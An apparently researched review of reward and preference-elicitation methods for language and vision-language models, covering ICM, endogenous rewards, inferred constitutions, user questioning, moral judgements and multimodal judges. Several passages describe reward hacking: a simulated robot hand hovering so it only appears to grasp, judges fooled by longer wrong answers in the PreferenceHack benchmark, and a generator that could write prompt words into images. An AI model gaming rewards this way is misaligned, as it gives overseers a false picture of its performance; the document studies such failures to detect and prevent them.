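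The experiment also revealed a weakness in the usual check for shortcuts, which is to test a method on data from another source. On maths problems, for instance, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. Methods that exploited such patterns also did well on the separate test data, because that data had the same patterns.

### What about fine-tuning on a model's own labels?

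Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, weak-to-strong training or ICM itself, so their results don't show that a model fine-tuned on ICM labels would fail in the same ways. But ICM's good results don't rule out those failures, because ICM was tested on the kind of benchmark that Canavan and colleagues criticise.

ICM may have similar problems. Bootstrapped prompting produces labels about as accurate as ICM's on ordinary benchmarks, but on factual questions its labels followed political leaning. ICM looks for labels that the model can predict from one another, and labels based on political leaning might be easier to predict than labels based on accuracy. Its check for contradictions would help only if those labels contradicted each other. ICM also has to label every claim true or false, so it cannot mark a question as unanswerable.

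Fine-tuning could correct some of these errors, since the students in the OpenAI experiments were usually more accurate than the labels they learned from. But Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best when the supervisor's errors were hard for the student to imitate. Errors that follow a salient feature are probably easy to imitate, because the student already represents that feature. More data may not help, since unsupervised methods mostly failed to improve with about 30,000 examples.

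Wen, the ICM paper's lead author, is more optimistic. In a forum comment, he argues that unsupervised and weakly supervised elicitation could work on superhuman tasks, and that researchers can find objective answers to some of these tasks indirectly. For example, a forecast that nobody can check today may be easy to check in a year. Such tasks would test ICM more fairly than school maths does. A more immediate test would be to fine-tune a model on ICM labels for the datasets that Canavan and colleagues have already published.

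## How do particular people's preferences get in?

Elicitation can only draw out what a model has already learned. Internet text contains a lot about what people generally call helpful, polite or true, so a base model can learn those concepts in pretraining. But the same text contains little or nothing about what one user wants this evening, or what a particular hospital tells its staff to avoid. Someone has to supply that information, whichever method turns it into a reward.

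### A hidden taste for the sun

Wen and colleagues showed this limit with a task designed to be impossible for internal coherence maximization (ICM). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, filtered them so that only one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, and always counted that poem as the better one. ICM, running on Llama 70B, then labelled the pairs with no instruction except to judge which poem was better, and did no better than random guessing.

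Labels based on the sun would have been perfectly consistent, but so would labels based on rhyme or length, and nothing in the task favoured the sun. A more capable model would have the same problem. This problem may also explain why Agarwal and colleagues found that training a model on its own confidence barely improved its predictions of individual people's values.

If the user knows the rule, one sentence in the prompt would probably be enough. A user who finds the rule hard to put into words can label a few examples or answer questions instead.

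### Putting the criterion in the prompt

Li and colleagues tested whether a prompt can steer the endogenous reward. They used a dataset in which the preferred response depends on the professional field, and computed the reward with a different system prompt for each of four fields. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the reward ranked correctly under each prompt.

| Prompt | Academic pairs | Business pairs | Literature and art pairs | Entertainment pairs |
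|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 76.9 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 |
| Business | 65.1 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
| Literature and art | 32.0 | 32.9 | 63.0 | 36.1 |
| Entertainment | 30.4 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 72.1 |

Each prompt did best on its own field. The literature and entertainment prompts scored well below 50% on all the other fields, so they often reversed the preferred ranking. A steerable reward should do this if preferences in the fields are opposed. However, the academic prompt did almost as well on business pairs as the business prompt.

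The prompts came from the paper that introduced the dataset, so they may fit the dataset's preferences better than a user's own description would. Pretraining text also covers these broad fields well. Li and colleagues argue that users could direct reinforcement learning towards their own values by changing the instruction, whereas a conventional reward model would need retraining. They tested only the rankings, not a policy trained on them.

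### Turning choices into written principles

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) infer principles that could explain people's choices between responses. They first show a language model one preference pair at a time and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They then group similar principles and keep one from each group. Finally, the model applies each remaining principle to every pair, deciding whether the principle favours the first response, favours the second or is irrelevant.

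By default, the method discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs or don't help predict the choices. It ranks the rest by correct verdicts minus incorrect ones, so a principle that is right on 40 pairs and wrong on 15 scores 25. The top few form a constitution, which goes into the prompt of an ordinary judge, so the method doesn't require training a reward model.

One test by Findeis and colleagues resembles the sun poems, except that it includes labels. They made 30 pairs, labelled to favour cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. With the inferred constitution in its prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced these choices much better than when it picked the "best" response. But the constitution came from the same 30 pairs, so this does not show that it would work on new ones.

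In a harder test, Findeis and colleagues reversed the human preferences in AlpacaEval, inferred constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 new ones. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 66% of the time with a constitution and 27% without one. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a written principle may not be enough if it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

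The method can also produce a constitution for one person. Findeis and colleagues chose two users of Chatbot Arena with different tastes, who had made 9 and 12 choices, and inferred three principles for each. Each constitution helped a judge reproduce that user's choices but worked poorly for the other user's. Because there were so few choices, the researchers again had no separate test set.

Findeis and colleagues also compared people born in two regions, using data from PRISM. The principles suggested that one group liked concise answers, while the other often wanted more detail. These are only possible explanations, since very different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well and none shows why people chose as they did. They warn that someone could pick an explanation that supports a prejudice.

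A principle can also be too specific. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) gives the example "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. That rule may make sense for one person, but it is useless for a dataset of many people's choices. Part of the paper's solution is to ask the model for more general principles at the start.

### Asking the user

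People often leave things out when they describe what they want, so in generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model asks them questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 388 people on three topics: which articles a person would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4 asked each person questions for five minutes, then used the conversation to predict their answers to new cases.

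The researchers had GPT-4 question people in one of three ways: inventing examples for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions or asking open-ended questions. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. The questions led to better predictions than the paragraph in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten on a measure that also took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph every time, though the difference on the moral topic was not statistically significant. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and the conversations did not appear to change their preferences.

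For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. This may have been chance, but some people's rules didn't match their own judgements. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A model following the written rule would have got that case wrong, whereas an invented example could have revealed the exception.

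### Choosing a useful question

GATE prompts GPT-4 for a question that is informative and easy to answer. A more formal approach is to estimate a question's value of information, which is how much the answer is likely to improve the assistant's decision.

Suppose an assistant has to choose a pasta recipe and thinks there is a 60% chance that the user eats meat and a 40% chance that the user is vegetarian. A meat sauce is worth 1 to a meat-eater and 0 to a vegetarian. A vegetable sauce is worth 0.5 to a meat-eater and 1 to a vegetarian. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is the vegetable sauce, with an expected value of 0.7. If it asks, it can always choose a sauce worth 1, so the question is worth 0.3. The user's favourite pasta shape might be just as uncertain, but asking about it would be worth little if the user would be happy with any shape.

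*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to AI assistants. One of its prompts lists several possible preference profiles, the probability of each and the user's earlier answers, for the model to write one question. Another lists a separate probability for each preference, which allows for users who fit none of the profiles.

The answers also have to reach the model that does the task. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) turns a new user's answers into a written profile. A second model uses the profile to write a response and is instructed to use neutral defaults for anything the user did not discuss.

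### Training a model to ask better questions

In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2026) train the questioner, the model that asks the user questions. GPT-4 writes a target answer based on a task and a description of an imaginary user. The questioner gets only the task. It holds ten conversations with another model playing the user. Each conversation's score is the log-probability that the untrained questioner assigns to the target answer after that conversation. If the target is a vegetarian recipe, for example, a conversation that reveals the user's diet should score higher than one about pasta shapes.

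The highest- and lowest-scoring conversations form a preference pair. Dou and Liu fine-tune the questioner on the higher-scoring one, then apply DPO to the pair, with separate losses for the questions and the final answer. An earlier method, STaR-GATE, trained only on the best conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's final answer to the untrained model's.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
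|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | 73.8% | 77.8% |
| DPO without fine-tuning first | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| TO-GATE | 83.2% | 81.5% |

For Mistral, the win rate fell to 77.5% when Dou and Liu left out the part that trains the questions, so better questions seem to account for some of the gain. But the users were simulated, and GPT-4 both wrote the target answers and judged the results. Li, Tamkin and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could imitate people well on articles and email addresses, but not on moral reasoning. Success with simulated users may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model can ask real people about their values.

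### Drawing moral judgements from base models

Moral judgements fall between general concepts and personal tastes, because people agree on many of them and disagree on others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used ICM to elicit such judgements from four base models.

The first dataset was a sample of 2,024 judgements from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced opinions on questions such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. Without ICM, the best base model, Llama 3.1 70B, matched them about 75% of the time.

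The second dataset, ETHICS, groups moral questions by framework, and Alizadeh and colleagues used 1,024 examples from each of four frameworks. The deontology examples are about whether an excuse for not doing a duty is reasonable, the justice examples are about whether someone's claim to deserve something is reasonable, and the utilitarian examples are about which of two experiences is more pleasant.

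| Framework | Model | Without ICM | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Common sense | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 70B | just under 80% | about 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

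Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but the examples may be part of the reason. In one, someone plays hide-and-seek with a younger brother, and the choice is between him giggling and him getting tired enough to nap. A model could fail to predict the majority's answer without being bad at weighing consequences.

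Accuracy here means agreement with particular annotators. English speakers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom labelled the short scenarios in ETHICS, and the dataset excludes ambiguous ones. The results therefore show that base models have learned moral views common in those countries. They don't show whether ICM's labels would match the views of people elsewhere, or whose views they would match when people disagree.

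A third test, for bias, combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people. The base models made errors on 12.0% of the statements and the chat models on 9.9%, compared with 4.1% for ICM. The improvement was largest for categories such as race, appearance and socioeconomic status, and smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

Part of this improvement may come from ICM's search for labels that are consistent with each other, since such labels would tend to give the same answer about a right whichever group the statement names. Some of the errors are also debatable, because half the test's statements are about the world as it is. A model that denies that people from North Korea have a certain right may be describing their situation correctly. All the models made far fewer errors when the statements said that people "should have" a right.

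Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model on Norm Bank, starting from 4,000 ICM labels. Its accuracy was between 71.3% and 75.4%, slightly below that of a reward model trained on human labels. Yet a policy trained on its scores won 71.7% of comparisons with a policy trained on the human-supervised model's scores. This surprising result suggests that the comparison measured something other than agreement with the human labels.

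### Whose values does a model use by default?

A common objection to eliciting values from a pretrained model is that its defaults reflect its training text, not values that anyone has agreed on. People who write more online have more influence on that text. When a question has no correct answer, the method may still favor one. Bootstrapped prompting, for example, marked every politically liberal answer as correct. One reader of the forum post by Wen and colleagues used ICM to label a set of everyday moral dilemmas and thought it had found a major source of variation among them, much as principal component analysis would.

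Wen and colleagues reply that people would still choose the values by writing the constitution that guides ICM's labels, and would check that the model interprets it as they intended, perhaps with help from other AI systems. This answers much of the objection, although someone still has to decide who writes the constitution.

A list of principles does not fully determine a decision. Suppose two principles favour a short answer and a third favours a more accurate one. A majority vote picks the short answer, but a judge that reads the whole list might decide that accuracy matters more. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches using principles inferred from three preference datasets. The judge and the vote agreed on only 73.4% of pairs, and the judge reproduced people's choices about 65% of the time.

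Models also interpret individual principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time, while the same model asked twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Rewriting vague principles raised agreement between the judge and the vote to 78.4%, but barely changed agreement between models. Clifford and colleagues suggest looking for pairs of responses where the verdict depends on the model or on how it combines the principles, and having people revise the principles before anyone trains on the labels.

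## Do these methods work for images, video and sound?

Li and colleagues argue that the endogenous reward, which they compute from a language model's logits, would work for any autoregressive model (one that produces its output token by token). They mention models that generate images, video and music, where human preferences are harder to collect than for text, but all their experiments use text. Other researchers have since tried similar scores on images, with mixed results, and there is much less evidence for video and sound.

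### What carries over from text

Computing the endogenous reward requires a sequence of tokens and the model's logits for each one. Vision-language models provide both, because they take images and text as a prompt and respond in text. Some image generators do too. Janus-Pro, for example, represents a picture as tokens from a fixed vocabulary and generates them one after another.

Many leading image generators are diffusion or flow models, which start with random noise and turn it into a picture over a few dozen steps, changing the whole picture at each step. They never choose from a list of possible next tokens, so they have no logits to put into the formula.

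### Log-probability as a judge of answers about images

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of the endogenous reward. It ranked responses about images by the log-likelihood that an ordinary vision-language model, not trained as a judge, assigned to them. It used two benchmarks. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has 5,211 pairs of responses with expert labels, and the best models at the time scored 72% on it. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs, 749 of which test for hallucination, such as describing an object that isn't in the picture.

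| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Log-likelihood, Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.1% | 52.5% |
| Log-likelihood, GLM-4.1V-9B | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Caption probe, Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.3% | 72.4% |

The log-likelihood scores are on average not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but they vary widely by category. Qwen3-VL-4B ranked 89.2% of pairs correctly when the task was to answer a question about a picture, slightly more than GPT-4o's published 87.2%, but only 19.1% of pairs about social bias. Results in the social bias category depend heavily on length, and probes that favour short responses do very well. A sum of log-probabilities would also favour short responses, so the low score may mean that the judge used an average per token instead, which would make this a looser test of the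 endogenous reward.

Log-likelihood was more useful for choosing among a model's own answers. On a set of hard questions about photographs, majority voting, which picks the most common of 16 answers, was wrong 32% of the time. Choosing by log-likelihood was 9.2 percentage points more accurate, and a trained probe was not significantly better than log-likelihood.

The caption probe in the last row is a linear probe on a frozen vision-language model. Li, Fan and colleagues trained it to score a human-written caption above an altered copy. If the caption mentions two brown horses beside a red fence, the fence might be blue in the copy. Nobody has to compare two responses, but the captions are still human supervision, and the researchers used a labelled benchmark to choose which layer to probe. On a newer benchmark, MMRB2, the probe averaged 59.9%, while the same 32-billion-parameter model scored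 64.6% when prompted to judge.

### Confident image generators make plain pictures

Rewarding confidence can improve a language model's mathematics, but it seems to make pictures worse. In *IRIS*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro with several outside reward models and tracked its self-certainty, the measure of confidence that Intuitor uses as a reward. Self-certainty fell as the pictures improved, but rose in a language model learning mathematics. When Janus-Pro was very certain, it tended to produce simple, uniform images.

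They therefore used low self-certainty as the reward. The table shows scores on WISE, a test of whether pictures reflect knowledge of the world.

| Reward | Janus-Pro-1B | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.278 | 0.469 |
| Human preference model | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| Object detector | 0.329 | 0.469 |
| Model fine-tuned to judge the match with the prompt | 0.370 | 0.485 |
| Low self-certainty | 0.376 | 0.471 |

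The smaller model improved about as much as it did with the best outside reward, but the larger one barely improved. Janus-Pro also wrote a description before each picture, and the reward covered both, so some of the gain may come from more detailed descriptions.

The endogenous reward is a different measure, but it also favours predictable output, so training an image generator on it could lead to plainer pictures. The result also weakens the claim that a confidence reward needs no outside judgement, because someone has to decide whether high or low confidence is better for a given task. Chen and colleagues decided this after seeing what happened with rewards based partly on human preferences.

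### Scoring the prompt instead of the picture

A diffusion model has no token probabilities of its own, but a vision-language model can supply them. In *PromptEcho* (2026), Liu, He and colleagues at Alibaba show a generated picture to a frozen model, Qwen3-VL-32B, and ask for a detailed description. They don't let the model write one. Instead, they calculate how likely it would be to write the prompt that produced the picture:

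reward = average over the prompt's tokens of log p(token | picture, earlier tokens)

Suppose the prompt is "two red cups", with one token per word. If the picture shows two red cups, the model might give the three words probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, for a reward of −0.14. If the picture shows three red cups, the probability of "two" might drop to 0.1, which would lower the reward to −0.84.

Scoring every picture for a prompt on the same words avoids a major weakness of the endogenous reward, because neither the length nor the wording of the text can favour one picture over another.

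Liu and colleagues used the reward to train two image generators. A Gemini model then compared pictures from each trained generator with pictures from its original version, judging which followed the prompt better. The trained Z-Image won 61.5% of comparisons and lost 34.7%, while the trained QwenImage-2512 won 53.3% and lost 37.0%. The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, but Z-Image also improved from 0.75 to 0.82 on GenEval, which uses very different prompts about objects, counts and positions.

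Asking Qwen3-VL-32B for a score worked much worse. Z-Image trained on these scores won 28.0% of comparisons with its original version and lost 31.3%. Qwen3-VL-32B often gave every picture for a prompt the same score, which left Z-Image nothing to learn from. Token probabilities preserved small differences between pictures, as they can when a model judges text.

The reward depends on what the vision-language model can detect, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not help with fine points of photographic style or subtle spelling mistakes. It also can't use step-by-step reasoning. In principle, a generator could exploit the reward by writing the words of the prompt inside the picture.

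### Steering a judge with a few labelled examples

Activation reward models use a few labels to improve a model's judgements without changing its weights (Chai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026, *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*). The method works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another.

The researchers first turn each labelled example into a question, such as whether a response meets certain criteria. They run the model on each question, record every head's output at the last token, and average each head's outputs over the examples. If a head's output were (1, 4) for one example and (3, 2) for another, the average would be (2, 3).

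Next, a reinforcement learning algorithm chooses which heads to use. Over 600 steps, it tries random sets of heads and becomes more likely to pick those that improve the model's judgements on labelled examples.

To score a new response, the researchers ask the same question about it and replace the chosen heads' outputs with the stored averages. The score is the probability that the model then answers "Yes". The weights stay the same, but choosing the heads still fits the judge to labels.

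The table gives results from the 2025 version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*. All rows except the last use Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The activation reward model had up to 130 labelled examples for each group of tasks.

| Method | RewardBench (text) | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 72.0% | 66.9% |
| Prompted judge with 8 examples | 74.6% | 66.0% |
| Majority of three judgements | 71.5% | 67.1% |
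| Probability of "Yes", no steering | 50.1% | 57.2% |
| Sparse attention vectors | 74.5% | 67.5% |
| Activation reward model | 77.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 87.6% | 55.4% |

Sparse attention vectors also use labelled examples and attention heads, but classify responses directly from the heads' outputs. On text, steering raised the accuracy of the "Yes" probability from chance to 77.2%. Steering with 12 examples gave 76.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on 130 examples gave 73.6%.

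The improvement on images was smaller and uneven. Compared with the prompted judge, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 98.2% on safety but fell by nearly three points on both correctness and knowledge. Chai and colleagues suggest that a few examples can define a safety rule well but can't cover a subject as varied as mathematics. The apparent win over GPT-4o is not convincing, because GPT-4o scored 55.4% in this comparison, far below its published score of 71.5% on Multimodal RewardBench.

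### PreferenceHack

Chai and colleagues also built PreferenceHack, a benchmark for reward hacking. Each example pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that GPT-4o mini has made longer, more heavily formatted or more positive in tone. Three of the benchmark's six parts use text alone, and the other three use images. Each part has 80 examples for steering and 920 for testing.

| Change to the wrong answer | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steered |
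|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, text | 3.9% | 1.4% | 78.4% |
| Formatted, text | 48.0% | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| More positive, text | 92.4% | 88.7% | 96.7% |
| Longer, with image | 22.4% | 18.8% | 84.3% |
| Formatted, with image | 55.8% | 48.3% | 75.5% |
| More positive, with image | 87.7% | 82.2% | 91.8% |

The prompted judges almost always chose the longer wrong answer when there was no image, and usually did so with one. Steering largely fixed this. However, in the parts about length, the wrong answer is the longer one in both the steering examples and the test pairs, so a judge that had only learned to prefer short answers would score close to 100%. The result shows that 80 examples can counter a known bias, but not that the judge has become better at recognising correct answers. An overcorrected judge could penalise long answers that are right. A fairer test would include pairs where the longer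 answer is correct.

These experiments judge existing responses, so they also leave open whether the score would hold up as a training reward.

### Adding vision to a text reward model

Preference data about images are scarce, but there are plenty for text. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, combined a vision-language model with a text reward model by arithmetic on their weights. This works because both models descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so each can be described by how far training moved its weights from that starting point:

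merged weight = original + λ × (vision model − original) + λ × (reward model − original)

If a weight is 1.0 in the original model, 1.3 in the vision model and 0.8 in the reward model, the merged weight with λ at 1 is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. The merged model keeps the vision model's image encoder and the reward model's final layer, which outputs the score. One of the best versions also discards some of the weight changes and scales up the rest.

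The table shows results for that version. On TextVQA (questions about text in pictures) and MMMU-Pro (university-level questions), the judge had to choose among eight answers from the vision model.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 48.2% | 29.2% |
| Vision model, prompted | 42.9% | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| Text reward model | 38.9% | 42.6% | 29.8% |
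| Text reward model with a description of the image | 43.8% | 43.2% | 30.9% |
| Merged model | 59.7% | 58.8% | 30.3% |
| Merged model, image removed | 44.5% | 36.2% | 32.1% |

The merged model was much better than either of its parts on the first two tests, and removing the image lowered its scores by 15 to 23 points, so it was using the image. On MMMU-Pro it did slightly better without the image. The researchers suggest that MMMU-Pro questions depend more on reasoning in text.

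Merging requires no further training, but it reuses a reward model already trained on preferences. Li, Lin and colleagues also used 400 labelled examples to choose settings such as λ. They didn't train a policy on the merged model's scores.

### How does a trained visual reward model compare?

In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues also start from text preferences, but they then train the reward model on examples in which a written caption replaces each image, and finally on images themselves. The text dataset contains more than 340,000 preference pairs and the visual one about 83,000, but the first two stages use only the most relevant examples.

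They used the reward model both to choose among eight responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B and to train that model with reinforcement learning. The table compares this reward model with one trained only on visual preferences. MMHal-Bench measures the hallucination rate, where lower is better, and LLaVA-Bench measures helpfulness.

| Reward model | Use | Hallucination rate | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
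| None | | 55.0% | 66.7 |
| Visual preferences only | Best of 8 | 47.9% | 73.6 |
| RoVRM | Best of 8 | 40.6% | 82.0 |
| Visual preferences only | Reinforcement learning | 53.2% | 72.8 |
| RoVRM | Reinforcement learning | 48.9% | 78.3 |

On another benchmark, AMBER, reinforcement learning with RoVRM cut the hallucination rate from 37.1% to 23.4%. The model also mentioned fewer of the objects actually in the images (48.2%, down from 50.3%), so a small part of the improvement may come from saying less.

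### Can a model reduce its own false descriptions?

Li, Fan and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination in a vision-language model by training it with DPO on preference pairs it had generated itself. They then measured how often its captions mentioned objects that weren't in the photograph.

| Source of the preference labels | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| No training | 44.6% |
| Random | 41.2% |
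| Automatic check of the objects mentioned | 41.4% |
| Caption probe | 39.0% |

Random labels produced more than half of the improvement, so most of it can't come from the probe's judgement. Some Qwen models similarly improve at mathematics with random rewards. RoVRM has better evidence that the reward model itself matters, though the comparison is only rough because the models and tests differ.

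Another approach was to train a new probe on the model's own outputs, which automatic checks had labelled right or wrong. About 70% of the training pairs were answers to questions, and the rest were captions. Choosing among 16 captions with this probe cut hallucinations by 5.1 points compared with the model's default caption. But it scored the lowest of three probes on VL-RewardBench, at 61.5%, and the two higher-scoring probes didn't reduce hallucinations when used the same way. One possible reason is that a benchmark contains other models' mistakes, which may differ from those a particular model makes. For captions, the same automatic check supplied both the training labels and the final measure, so the improvement may be limited to the kinds of object that the check can detect.

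Models can also generate their own questions. *EvoLMM* (2025) describes a system in which one part generates questions about unlabelled images and another answers each question several times. The more the answers agree, the larger the reward. As with majority voting on text, this could reinforce mistakes the model makes consistently.

### Rewards for agents that act

A vision-language model can also provide the reward for training an agent, such as a simulated robot. In 2024, Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP, a model that can measure how well an image matches a description. The reward was the match between the current view of the simulation and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses this way, including kneeling and the lotus position, without any human preference labels. Only the largest of four versions of CLIP gave a reward good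 enough to learn from.

A single picture contains little information about depth, which an agent can exploit. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A vision-language model can make the same mistake as the people did. If a robot arm is supposed to touch a target, it may appear to succeed by stopping anywhere on the line between the camera and the target.

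Changing the camera angle at random during training makes the camera harder to fool, because two objects that overlap from one angle usually don't from another. This fixes errors of perspective but not other visual mistakes. The problem is a simple version of the one in eliciting latent knowledge, where a thief fools the camera that watches a diamond.

### Does the judge look at the image?

A reward model for images can often identify the right answer from the text alone, for instance because the better responses in its training data share a style. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that multimodal reward models rely on such shortcuts and generalise worse as a result. It proposes training a second reward model with the images removed. The image probably matters in the examples this text-only model gets wrong, so those examples are given more weight when training the main model.

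Policies can take the same shortcut, even when the reward is a check of the final answer. According to *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), reinforcement learning can raise scores on vision-language benchmarks without any visual information in training. The researchers designed scenes in which the model could answer correctly only by finding an object in the picture. Training on these raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the object from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training with blank grey pictures gave almost none of this gain, and adding a caption that contained the answer cut the gain by nearly two thirds. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to use the image, unless researchers also test the model with the image removed or replaced.

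### Video and sound

Prompted judges do worse on video than on still images. *VideoRewardBench* (2025) tested 28 multimodal reward models, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human preferences 63.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 57% for GPT-4o. Newer models may do better, and training for the task can also help. *BaseReward* (2025) compared several ways of building a multimodal reward model. In one of them, the method behind Seed 1.5-VL, a model directly picks the better of two responses. This worked fairly well without reward training and noticeably better with it.

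Most of the evidence for sound concerns trained reward models. *Omni-Reward* (2025) includes tasks with audio in its benchmark, and the model it trained averaged 73.7% across all tasks, excluding ties. There seems to be no published test of the endogenous reward on video or music.

When a model uses both sound and images, a reward may improve its use of one but not the other. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tested several rewards in which a judge scored a model's description of what it saw and heard. One reward weighted the visual and audio scores equally, but the judge awarded the visual score about three times as often. Training with it made the model's answers depend more on the image but did not change how much they depended on the audio.
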